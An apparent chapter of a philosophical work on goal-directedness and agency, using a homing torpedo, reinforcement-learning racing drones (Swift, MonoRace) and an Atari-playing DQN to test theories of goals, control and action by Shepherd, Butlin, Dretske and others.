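A simple homing torpedo might have two hydrophones, or underwater microphones, one on each side of its nose. The rudder turns the torpedo towards the side that registers more sound, so it heads for the source of the noise and explodes on contact. A crew that expects an attack can tow a noisemaker behind the ship, as some did in the Second World War. If the noisemaker is louder than the ship's propellers, the torpedo turns towards it and blows it up.

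The torpedo failed if its goal was the ship, but succeeded if its goal was the loudest noise in the area. Its goal could also have been a zero difference between the two hydrophones' signals, since that difference is the only quantity its steering circuit corrects.

The third reading has some support in psychology. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, complained that psychologists had failed to describe control from the point of view of the behaving system. A description of the torpedo from that point of view would not mention ships, because the steering circuit receives only two sound levels. The goal-failure objection would then lose its force, since the relevant quantity is always present inside the torpedo.

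But a zero difference does not fit the 1943 definition, which requires a relation to some other object or event. It also fits the behaviour badly. In a silent sea both hydrophones register nothing, so the difference is zero, and a torpedo running through empty water would count as having reached its goal. The difference is also zero when the noise is directly behind, but the slightest swerve then makes one side louder, and the torpedo turns until it faces the source. Its steering therefore holds only one of the two headings at which the difference is zero. One can add that the noise must be in front, but then the goal is no longer just a difference between two readings.

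The choice of goal also affects how much control the torpedo seems to have. Suppose a navy fires it at a ship 100 times, a decoy louder than the ship is present in 40 of the runs, and the torpedo always hits the loudest source. By the kind of count Shepherd uses, it scores 0.6 for hitting the ship and 1.0 for hitting the loudest source. Picking the goal with the highest score doesn't settle which goal the torpedo has, because "ending up somewhere in the sea" would also score 1.0.

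### What the torpedo would have done

The most obvious repair is to define a system's goal counterfactually, as whatever it would reach, adjusting its course as necessary, if conditions were right. A torpedo fired into empty water still has a goal, since it would have hit a noisy ship if one had been there. This answers the goal-failure objection when the surroundings cause the failure. It helps less with the machine that overshoots. If that machine would miss under any conditions, we have to imagine a different machine with better damping to give it a goal. But if we may change the machine enough, even a clock would count as seeking ships.

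Counterfactuals also narrow the list of candidate goals. If the ship stops its engines and drifts silently, the torpedo goes past it. If a raft makes the same noise, the torpedo hits the raft. So "noise" describes what the torpedo pursues better than "ship" does. But an experimenter could also seal a small speaker over each hydrophone and vary the volume as the torpedo turned, just as a real ship's noise would vary. The torpedo would steer as before with no noise in the water. Each such experiment moves the goal further inwards, from the ship towards the signals in the torpedo's own sensors. Eventually the torpedo can hardly make a mistake, because anything that could have misled it now counts as part of its goal.

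Tugby adds a family of counterexamples taken from debates about dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so it is false that it would catch one. Or suppose a bird of prey is trying to kill its victims but systematically only wounds them. Both what it does and what it would do suggest that its goal is to wound. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the claim trivial if interference is whatever prevents the outcome, and a list of every possible interference would never end.

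Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a real power of certain complex systems. A power is directed at an outcome even if the outcome never occurs, and on this view the power explains what the system would do. This accounts well for systems that fail to reach their goals, though Tugby admits that impossible goals may still be a problem. But the torpedo has powers to hit noisy ships, to hit noisemakers and to equalise two readings. Even if each power has a definite outcome by its nature, one still needs a reason to call one of those outcomes the goal.

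### Representing the goal

Another repair treats the goal as something represented inside the system. A state can represent what is absent, so this answers the goal-failure objection. It also gives the natural account of the man without matches and the driver who mistakes Jones for Smith. Tugby worries that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to contain literal representations. The torpedo supports his worry, since its circuit compares two sound levels and no part of it represents a ship.

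A more elaborate torpedo would be a better candidate. Suppose it stores a recording of the propellers of one class of ship and steers only towards noises that match. If engineers replaced the recording, the torpedo would pursue something else in the same waters. This is evidence for representation of the same kind that the thermostat's dial provides. But a decoy that played the same recording would also attract the torpedo, so its behaviour does not settle whether the recording represents a class of ship or only a pattern of sound. The goal-indeterminacy objection therefore still applies, now to the content of the representation.

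### A history of design or selection

Engineers built the torpedo to sink ships, so one could say that its goal is to hit a ship and that it fails if it hits a decoy. This answers both objections. As Tugby observes in *Teleology*, a knife is for cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, and no future event has to act backward in time to make that true. In living things, natural selection can take the designer's place. Barandiaran and Rama report in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that most philosophers who explain meaning by biological norms still base those norms, and with them the possibility of error, on evolutionary history.

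An explanation of purposes in other terms cannot appeal to a designer's intentions, because intentions already involve purposes. Selection avoids this circularity but can be imprecise. If a frog's ancestors survived by snapping at small dark moving things, most of which were flies, selection favoured both snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things. Similarly, engineers who tested their torpedoes only against noisemakers would have selected designs for hitting noisemakers, even if they intended the torpedoes to sink something else.

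Judging a device's goal by its history can also give a different result from judging it by how the device works now. If goals depend on history, as they do on Dretske's account, one torpedo might have a goal while an identical one that came together by accident has none. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed to the opposite case, a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent victims against its designer's intentions. Those victims need to know what the weapon will steer towards, which they cannot learn from its official purpose.

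These seem best treated as answers to two questions: what the torpedo is for, which is sinking ships, and what it steers towards, which is noise. A decoy works because it makes the noise without being a ship. The history repair answers both objections only for the first question. For the second, counterfactual experiments remain the better evidence, though they do not settle whether the torpedo steers towards the noise itself or some signal further inside the torpedo.

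### Marbles and value

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that theories based on patterns of behaviour attribute goals to far too many things. For example, a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any starting position, and after any push that does not knock it out. Rosenblueth and colleagues could originally have excluded the marble as passive, since the push supplies the energy. But in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that passive behaviour, such as the movement of a compass, can be purposeful, which makes the marble hard to exclude.

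The philosopher Ernest Nagel hoped that a complexity condition would exclude such cases. Bedau tests versions of this idea with a series of pendulums. If a goal-directed system needs two independent forces to restore it, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies, because both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back. If the forces must also be coordinated, that pendulum is excluded, but so are the kidneys and muscles that together regulate the water in a mammal's blood, since each responds separately to the concentration. Nagel also required the balance to depend on how the system is built, as it does with a governor that regulates a steam engine. The marble meets this condition too, because it stops returning if the bowl is smashed.

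Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its movements lack value. If an animal had an organ that worked like a marble in a bowl and helped it keep its balance, the physics would be the same, but the marble's movements would be good for something and would contribute to a goal. Bedau presents value as necessary for having a goal but does not claim that it is sufficient.

He also argues that behavioural theories assign faulty systems the wrong goal. Suppose the torpedo's left hydrophone has lost some sensitivity. The readings now match only when the noise is somewhat to the left, so the torpedo reliably keeps its target to one side of its nose. A behavioural theory would count that offset as the torpedo's goal, whereas a theory based on value counts it as a fault, because the navy benefits when the torpedo hits a ship and gains nothing from the offset. Appealing to value therefore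 helps with the goal-indeterminacy objection. Bedau also accounts for failure, in a note, by allowing that somebody may merely have believed or intended the system to be of value. But that brings back the designer's intentions, and the torpedo's value is still its value to the people who fired it.

### Whose purpose it is

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to cybernetics on the grounds that a servomechanism, a machine that corrects itself by feedback, may carry out a purpose but has none of its own. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct his positive argument that metabolism distinguishes the beings that act with purpose. An organism must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or it dies, so it has something at stake in what it does. A torpedo exists whether or not its motor is running, and hitting the target only destroys it.

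The example of the weapon that turns on innocent victims provides part of a reply. If a machine's goal were only its designer's purpose, the machine could not be directed against that purpose. Its direction must therefore depend at least partly on its own organisation. This seems right, but it does not answer Jonas's claim that nothing matters to the torpedo.

Jonas's standard also has trouble with purposeful acts that end the actor's life. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and people sometimes give up their lives for a cause. A defender of Jonas can answer that such purposes arise only in beings that have had to keep themselves going. Barandiaran and Rama develop a view of this kind, in which an organism's goals belong to a network of means and ends tied to its self-maintenance. The link between goals and survival is then quite indirect, and the defender would need to say how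 indirect it can be before a machine that recharges its own battery also counts as having goals.

Benefit also seems to have little to do with guidance in Frankfurt's sense. A man who idly drums his fingers on a table may gain nothing by it, but he is the one moving them. Even if Jonas is right that nothing is at stake for a torpedo, it is still an open question whether the torpedo steers itself.

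## A racing drone flown by a trained network

Engineers decided how the thermostat, the autopilot and the torpedo should respond to an error, but with reinforcement learning they decide only what to reward. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly this way.

### How Swift flies

Human drone racers steer their drones through a series of square gates while wearing headsets that show video from the drones. Swift replaces the pilot with a perception system and a policy. The perception system combines camera images with readings from motion sensors to estimate where the drone is, how fast it is moving and which way it is facing. A separate neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images, which helps correct the estimate.

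The policy never receives the images. It receives 31 numbers:

- 15 give the drone's position, velocity and orientation.
- 12 give the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone.
- 4 repeat the policy's previous command.

From these the policy computes the total thrust and the desired speed of rotation about each of three axes. It can revise its commands about 100 times a second, because new motion estimates arrive at that rate and each command takes 8 milliseconds to compute.

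Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator that ran 100 drones at once. At every step, the reward had four parts:

reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash

The progress term was proportional to how much closer the drone had moved to the next gate since the previous step. The view term was higher when the camera pointed at the gate's centre, because seeing the gate improves the position estimate. The third term favoured smooth commands. Hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space subtracted 5 points from the reward and ended the run. The reward did not depend on other drones or on winning.

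During training, a second network, the critic, learned to estimate how well the policy was doing, and the optimizer used these estimates to improve the policy. The drone did not use the critic in flight. Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

A policy trained only in simulation flies badly in reality, because the simulated aerodynamics are partly wrong and the real drone's estimates of its position drift. The team therefore flew the drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras tracked its true position. They used the recordings to model both kinds of error, added these models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

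### The races

Swift raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich in June 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and the pilots had a week to practise on it. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also had the fastest time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

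Swift raced on a track that its developers had been able to measure. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology competed in Abu Dhabi on a track and with drones that the organisers supplied. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's system, which used one camera and no external tracking. It knocked out three human world champions and reached 100 kilometres per hour. But in January 2026 a human pilot, Minchan Kim, beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, by five heats to four, as Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*.

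### A controller without a written rule

An autopilot's designer specifies how much bank to apply for each degree of heading error. In Swift, about 21,000 weights together take the place of such a rule, and nobody chose them individually. The network also stores no desired speed, height or path.

The input closest to a set-point is the position of the next gate. But the drone is supposed to fly through the gate, not stay there, and the system then supplies the position of the following one. A policy that simply flew to each gate as fast as possible would often arrive badly placed for the gate after. Swift took tighter turns than the human pilots, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it optimised over longer stretches of track, whereas human pilots plan at most one gate ahead. The inputs describe only one gate, but on a track that never changes, the drone's position is enough to determine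 what comes later. The weights can therefore reflect the whole route even though no part of the network lists it.

Swift's policy outputs set-points for an ordinary lower-level feedback controller, which adjusts the motors. The policy thus replaces the autopilot's outer loops but leaves an inner loop that engineers wrote. MonoRace also removes the inner loop. Its network, which has three layers of 64 neurons, sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

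Swift's and MonoRace's policies both clearly compensate for unexpected forces. On MonoRace's fastest lap, the forces on the drone differed from those in the standard simulation, at times by more than 30 per cent, but the drone stayed stable and finished. After a gust, Swift's policy computes a command for wherever the drone now is. Neither policy has to return to a line, as an autopilot that holds a track does.

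In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. The controller was faster in ideal conditions, but it could not complete a lap once the simulator included realistic aerodynamics or errors in the position estimates. Swift completed the track in every condition. The comparison initially favored Swift because only Swift had trained on data from real flights. The other methods improved when the team gave them the same model of the estimation errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

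### How far the control extends

Swift won 15 of its 25 races, but this win rate of 0.6 is a poor measure of its control. The policy had no input about its opponent, so it could hardly have planned to beat one. Completing the course is a more plausible goal. Swift lost eight races because of collisions, so it completed at most 17 of 25, or 0.68. Without the four races it lost by hitting the other drone, the figure is at most 17 of 21, or 0.81. Either figure fits Shepherd's definition, provided that one says whether the circumstances include other drones. Other drones also affected MonoRace, which flew into another team's drone in a race for four autonomous drones and came third.

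In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. Strength is how likely the disposition is to show itself in suitable conditions, and robustness is how wide the range of those conditions is. A dog that sits nearly every time its master tells it to, but ignores everyone else, has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit on command. Swift's ability to fly the course was also strong but not very robust.

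Human pilots can hit something at full speed and, if the drone still works, carry on. Swift was never trained to do this, because a crash ended the run in the simulator and so no recovery could be rewarded. Each run began at a random gate with the drone in a slightly disturbed state, which gave the policy practice with small deviations. Its control seems to have extended to roughly the disturbances it met in training. The same weakness decided the 2026 final, when the institute's drone clipped a gate in the ninth heat and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, told Dajani that Kim had also fallen during the contest but had been able to continue.

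A change in lighting could make Swift's perception system fail, because the system relied on the track looking as it had in training. Al Shehhi reported the same sensitivity in the institute's drone. But in Swift, such a change can reach the policy only as errors in its 31 input numbers. The policy may then issue commands that would have been right if the numbers had been accurate, much as a careful driver may speed because the speedometer reads low. This counts as a gap in control if the candidate agent is the whole drone, but if the agent is only the policy, the fault lies in its input.

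One of MonoRace's networks crashed in two of its first four flights, both times because violent manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer beyond its range and corrupted the position estimate. Bahnam and colleagues changed how the system estimated its position without changing the network, which then completed three flights out of three. Seven flights are too few to establish a success rate, but the cause of the crashes is clear from the logs.

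### Selecting and coordinating

Swift's policy has many possible inputs and a continuous range of possible commands, so it has more of the structure that Wu describes than a thermostat does. At a given position and speed, the drone could usually turn earlier or later, and the weights determine which it does. But Swift does not choose between strategies, and always flew for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues observed that human pilots decide lap by lap whether to push for speed, and may slow down to avoid a crash when they have a clear lead. MonoRace's engineers trained several networks, some faster and others safer, and chose the fastest to race against the human pilots.

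Swift's policy coordinates its outputs better than the separate loops on flight 006 did. It sets thrust and rotation together, and its training rewarded commands that balanced progress against the risk of a crash. The policy also affects what the drone perceives, since turning the drone turns the camera.

The policy falls short of the executive system that Buehler describes because it cannot change what the gate detector looks for or select which sensor to rely on. It uses estimates from other parts of the drone, and those parts run in much the same way whatever the policy computes. The policy therefore seems to steer the drone without controlling the system as a whole.

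### Can a reactive network have a plan?

Swift's policy is reactive in that its output depends only on the current 31 numbers, and it keeps no memory between steps apart from the copy of its last command. It could still have a plan-state, because Shepherd's requirements, as set out earlier, do not mention how long a plan must last. A representation of a coming manoeuvre that the network recomputed 100 times a second could steer the drone just as well as one held in memory. Whether Swift has a plan-state depends on whether anything in it represents what is to be done.

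The gate coordinates are one candidate. An experimenter could feed the policy false coordinates in mid-flight. If the drone then headed for the false location, the coordinates would be guiding it. But they give only the location of a gate, which a spectator could also know without planning to fly through it.

The commands fit Shepherd's first requirement better, because "rotate this fast" describes something to be done. In Swift, the inner controller then carries out the command. But almost any device with an output issues commands. If each command were a plan-state, even the signal that switches on a heater would qualify, and plans would be too common to distinguish one kind of system from another.

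Calling the policy's weights its plan, because they contain what it has learned about flying the course, raises the same difficulty as the thermostat's wiring. Better evidence of a plan would be activity inside the network that corresponds to a manoeuvre before it begins. If researchers altered that activity, the flight should change to match. A reactive network could in principle have such activity.

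The most explicit plan is outside the network. Swift has a map of the track, but the policy has no memory of which gates it has passed, so another part of the system must keep count and supply the next one. This ordered series of gates fits Brand's model of a plan quite well and resembles the autopilot's stored waypoints. People set the order of the gates, and the optimizer produced the skill of flying through them.

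### Intentions, habits and skills

Swift's policy is model-free, so it does not choose commands by predicting where they will lead. The simulator served only to train it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such policies can still have intentions. They compare a trained policy to fast, intuitive human thinking, in which a person recognises a situation and responds without working anything out. Philosophers already accept that many habitual actions are intentional, such as changing gear while talking, which a driver does without deliberating.

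Ashton and Franklin also cite the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't include planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the reward function may provide the wanting.

They are right that intention does not require deliberation on each occasion, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Swift's reward function was used in training and was not on board during the races, so it shows what the optimizer favoured, not what goal the policy had in flight. Identifying a trained policy's goal, if it has one, requires separate evidence. The belief is also hard to find, because the critic, the component closest to having an expectation about outcomes, was not on board either.

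The comparison with human habit has another problem. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action can be intentional if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention in the past. The driver once decided to learn to drive, and today she decided to go somewhere. Nothing suggests that Swift's policy ever formed an intention that could make its later responses intentional.

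Perhaps, then, it has only habits. Haas notes in *Reinforcement learning* that researchers use differences between learning algorithms to distinguish habit-based from goal-directed systems in people and animals. In a standard test for the difference, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat then presses less, it was pressing to get the food, but if it presses as much as before, the pressing was a habit.

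Swift would do badly on a test of this kind. If the organisers announced that the slowest drone to finish would win, a human pilot would slow down at once, but Swift's policy would fly as before until somebody retrained it. Swift also didn't slow down when it had a clear lead, which looks like the same failure to adjust. That is weaker evidence, because the policy had no information about its opponent, and a human pilot who could not tell that she was ahead would not slow down either.

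On the other hand, "habit" suggests a fixed routine, which poorly describes a drone that corrects its flight 100 times a second. In Gilbert Ryle's well-known distinction between habit and skill, a habitual performance copies earlier ones, while a skilled performer adapts to what is new and keeps learning from each attempt. Swift's frozen policy can adapt to a position it has never been in, but it doesn't learn from one lap to the next, so it has only one of Ryle's two marks of skill.

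Kasirzadeh and McGeer start from Ryle's distinction between habit and skill, and conclude that reinforcement learners have a third, "blended" kind of ability, which is neither habit nor skill as people have them. They contrast all three kinds with dispositions like fragility. A vase is fragile because of how it is made, but a person or a dog has to practise to acquire an ability, and loses it without further practice. They think rule-based programs have only dispositions like the vase's.

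A third category does suit Swift. Its policy acquired its ability through something very like practice, but could be stored on a disk for years without flying and still keep that ability. However, Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as intentionally attempting something and then adjusting in response to feedback. By that definition, we would have to know that the untrained network had intentions before we could say that it practised. If the attempts need not be intentional, the network's training can count as practice, but that training is then no evidence of intention.

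It is also unclear who did the practising, because the policy produced the attempts but the optimizer made the adjustments. Team member Robin Ferede told ESA (2025) that the engineers fine-tuned MonoRace's network again between runs at the 2025 championship. A human pilot who improves between heats has learned from her own flying, whereas the drone improved because its engineers changed the network.

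## An Atari-playing network during and after training

Swift's engineers finished training it before its first race, so the optimizer never steered the drone in a race. In a video game, the optimizer can keep running while the network plays, or an engineer can switch it off, and someone watching the screen might not notice the difference for hours. A video game therefore makes it easier to ask whether the trained policy or the algorithm that trains it is in control.

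In 2015, researchers at DeepMind described a deep Q-network, or DQN, that learned to play Atari games about as well as people do. It receives the pixels on the screen, outputs joystick moves and earns reward when the score goes up. In one of its games, Breakout, the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Imagine four Breakout players:

- The learner is a DQN whose optimizer is still running.
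- The frozen network is the same DQN after engineers have switched the optimizer off.
- The imitator is another network, which engineers have trained to make the same move as the frozen network on every screen. It learned from recorded screens and moves, without playing.
- The planner learns a model of the game and uses the model to work out its moves.

### How reward reaches earlier moves

DQN estimates the value of each available move, meaning the total reward likely to follow it, with later reward counting for less. It usually makes the move with the highest estimated value. But the game provides only the score, not the true values, and sliding the paddle scores nothing until the ball hits a brick some time later.

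Q-learning, the method that gives DQN its name, corrects each estimate using what happens one step later:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value in next position − old value)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and every value starts at zero. A player can take 1 point, which ends the round, or wait, which earns no points but leads to a second position. The only move there earns 10 points and ends the round.

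The first grab raises the value of grabbing to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The first wait leaves the value of waiting at zero, because the move in the second position still has a value of zero. The player then collects the 10 points, which raises the value of that move to 5. When the player waits again, the value of waiting rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25, which is higher than the value of grabbing. With more tries, the value of grabbing approaches 1 and the value of waiting approaches 9. After one try of each, though, grabbing had the higher value, so a player that always made the move with the highest value would have kept grabbing. To avoid this, Q-learners make some moves at random.

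A planner can learn sooner that waiting is better. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of the positions that follow each move and another of the rewards. It calculates the total reward of every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, then makes the first move of the best sequence. R-Max would need far too many table entries for Breakout, but it could handle this small game. Once it has tried every move in every position, it can calculate from its tables that waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and grabbing is worth 1.

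The two methods also respond differently if the 10 points disappear. Suppose each player starts many rounds in the second position and finds nothing there. Once the planner's table includes this, the planner grabs at the next opportunity. The Q-learner's value for waiting is still 2.25, because that value changes only when the Q-learner waits. It would have to wait twice more, lowering the value to about 1.1 and then 0.6, before grabbing had the higher value. In the psychologists' test with the rat and the unappealing food, this continued waiting would count as habit. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a textbook that likewise compares learning without a model to habit and learning with one to goal-directed behaviour.

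### Dretske's conditions and Butlin's objection

Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this kind of governance has to come from learning. As Butlin states the theory, a type of output can be an action only if:

- some type of internal state correlates with a feature of the environment
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state
- it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

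A particular output is then an action if such a state causes it through the connection that learning established. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because the pellets taste good, that state comes to cause pecking. DQN also seems to meet the conditions. Some pattern of activity in the network presumably correlates with the ball falling to the left, and training connects that pattern to moving the paddle left because that is where the ball is.

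Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin replies that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this is not a full justification but grants Dretske the requirement, because he thinks the theory has a different problem.

The problem is that the theory also counts image classifiers as agents. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigned a probability to each category for a given photograph, and the optimizer then used the correct label to adjust the weights. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with pandas, and because of that correlation the network learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. AlexNet meets all three conditions, yet it does not seem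 to pursue any goal.

AlexNet's task is not too simple to involve action, since a pigeon that sorted photographs by pecking at them would be acting. But the pigeon would peck to get grain, whereas AlexNet's answers get it nothing. They do not even affect which photograph comes next. Butlin therefore proposes an "instrumental view", on which something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

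1. At least some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, and this selectivity comes from a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

The Q-learner meets the second condition when the value of waiting rises to 2.25, since waiting gains value only because of where it leads. Butlin also counts methods that average the total reward that followed each move. He excludes a robot programmed to run a particular maze, because it did not learn its useful movements.

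He also excludes most programs that learn only which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever does not change the situation they face next. This exclusion is harder to accept. Such a program comes to pull a particular lever because pulling it has brought reward, which looks like a minimal form of acting for a reward. It also has to find the best lever by trying them, whereas AlexNet was given the right answer every time during training. One could draw the line at that difference instead and still count DQN, but not AlexNet, as an agent.

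Butlin connects agency with having goals. The part of AlexNet that detects pandas has a function, as a heart does, but he thinks goals belong to whole systems, because whole systems, not their parts, interact with an environment over an episode. This partly answers the question of whose guidance it is. But we also need to know what the system includes, and with DQN we still have to decide whether the optimizer is part of it.

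### The frozen network, the imitator and the duplicate

Butlin prefers to count an output as an action if the right kind of learning produced it. On this view, DQN becomes an agent gradually as it learns, and it still acts after engineers freeze it. Butlin also sees some attraction in defining agents as things that can learn from the consequences of what they do. An untrained DQN would then already be an agent, and it would stop being one when frozen. The first view seems better, since a person who could no longer learn anything new would still be acting when she used her old skills.

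The imitator is not an agent on Butlin's view, even though it moves the paddle exactly as the frozen network does. Its training resembled AlexNet's, with screens in place of photographs and the frozen network's moves in place of labels. That training did not depend on what a move led to. The consequences of the moves help explain the imitator's behaviour only because they explain where its training data came from.

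Suppose engineers copy the frozen network's weights to a second computer. If the original acts, surely the copy does too. But copying a file is no more sensitive to consequences than training by imitation. In both cases, DQN's learning explains the new system's moves only indirectly, so Butlin needs a reason to treat the copy and the imitator differently. He could say that the copy has the same weights that rewards shaped, whereas imitation produced new ones. This difference is real, but it would have to justify treating the two systems differently even though they make the same moves.

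A more extreme case is a duplicate with no history, such as the "swampman" of philosophical thought experiments, a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that a swampman would not immediately be an agent. By the same reasoning, a network whose randomly generated weights happened to match those of the frozen DQN would play Breakout without performing any actions.

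That verdict is awkward if we want to know what steers the paddle. If someone nudges the ball off course, the frozen network and its lucky duplicate both move the paddle to follow it, so both pass Frankfurt's test of compensation. They also score the same on Shepherd's measure, because it depends on what a system would do and which states would cause it, not on how the system came about.

History is more plausible as a source of standards. If the frozen network misses the ball, it has failed by a standard that its training established, but nothing in the duplicate's past makes a miss a failure. As with the torpedo, what a system is for and what it steers towards may be separate questions.

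Butlin anticipates the suggestion that whether a system acts depends on what is happening inside it when it produces an output. He objects that such accounts have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning. But the two compute different things. The last layer of the frozen DQN contains an estimate of future reward for each move, and the network's choice depends on those estimates, whereas AlexNet's last layer contains probabilities for labels. The lucky duplicate would have the same reward estimates as the frozen DQN, and they would be equally accurate. The imitator might have none, because it only had to learn which move to make. An account based on present structure could therefore include the duplicate but exclude AlexNet and perhaps the imitator. Its defenders would have to explain what makes those numbers estimates of reward, and a natural answer is that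 the network learned them from rewards. History may therefore be hard to avoid entirely, even for someone who thinks the duplicate acts.

### Planning and acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners in general satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He argues that those that plan by searching ahead with a model of their environment can also do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons.

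In the small game, the planner waits because, according to its tables, waiting leads to the second position, where 10 points are available. If an experimenter changed either entry, the planner's move could change accordingly. The Q-learner's value of 2.25 indicates that waiting is good but not why.

The planner is also a better candidate for having a plan-state than anything in Swift's policy. It selects an ordered sequence of moves for the reward they lead to, so the sequence fits Brand's model of a plan well. The sequence also helps produce the behaviour, since the player makes the first move in the sequence.

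According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the essential property of an agent is the ability to model counterfactual outcomes of its actions. The planner clearly has this ability, but DQN is a borderline case because it estimates how much reward would follow from moves it doesn't make, but not how those moves would change the game.

In Butlin's view, a program that plans with a model supplied by a programmer is not an agent, because it has not learned to act as it does. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses two players of noughts and crosses that always make the same moves. One searches through the possible continuations, and the other looks up each move in a giant table. The player that searches seems more goal-directed. Strangely, if a programmer gave it the rules and the table came from Q-learning, only the player with the table would be an agent by Butlin's conditions.

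Butlin may be right that such planners have little autonomy because they depend on knowledge their programmers supplied, but a player that considers where each move leads before making it is at least as sensitive to consequences as one that consults a table. Learning and search seem to be two ways the effects of a move can explain why a system makes it, and Butlin's argument from AlexNet does not show that search also needs learning.

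### Would the player adapt?

A rival view treats the training algorithm as the better candidate for agency. On this view, an agent learns about its environment, uses what it has learned to plan how to reach a goal, and carries out the plan. The training algorithm does something like this, with the policy as its plan. It also succeeds in a much wider range of circumstances, since the same algorithm can learn many Atari games, while a network trained on one of them loses its ability to play it when engineers train it on another. A policy would be an agent in its own right only if it could learn within an episode, without help from an optimizer. Alex Turner warns in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* that people who use "agent" for any trained policy assume what they should be trying to find out.

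*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into a causal test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose instead that the cheese is usually on the left, or that the ice usually makes the mouse slip. Either change alone makes left the better choice, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will switch.

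If the joystick in Breakout were reversed, the command for left would move the paddle right. The learner would play badly at first and then improve. The planner would also adapt if it kept updating its tables. The frozen network and the imitator would keep sending the paddle away from the ball. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent but that the frozen policy, in general, is not. They treat the thermostat the same way. It would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

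The test reveals a limit that a nudge to the ball does not, because the frozen network can correct for a change in the ball's path but not for a change in what its own corrections do. However, a system that fails to adapt may still have been steering before the change. If a car's steering suddenly reversed, the driver would probably crash before she got used to it, even though she had been driving the car until then. Kenton and colleagues can reply that she, unlike the frozen network, would adapt if somebody explained the change to her. That ability makes her a more capable agent than the network, but she doesn't rely on it to steer on an ordinary day.

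Including the process that created a system also makes it harder to say who controls a particular game. Once engineers have switched the optimizer off, it cannot move the paddle, just as the autopilot's designers could not fly flight 006. A comment on *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which they write that a policy "alone is sufficient to determine behavior". While the optimizer is running, it corrects the network's tendencies based on past scores, but the network still makes each move. The policy therefore seems to control the paddle whether or not the optimizer is on. The policy and the optimizer are jointly responsible for the improvement from one game to the next.

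MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts and to what range of changes. For example, a species may grow warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. The learner needs many games to cope with a reversed joystick, so it adapts more slowly than a person, who might need a few seconds.

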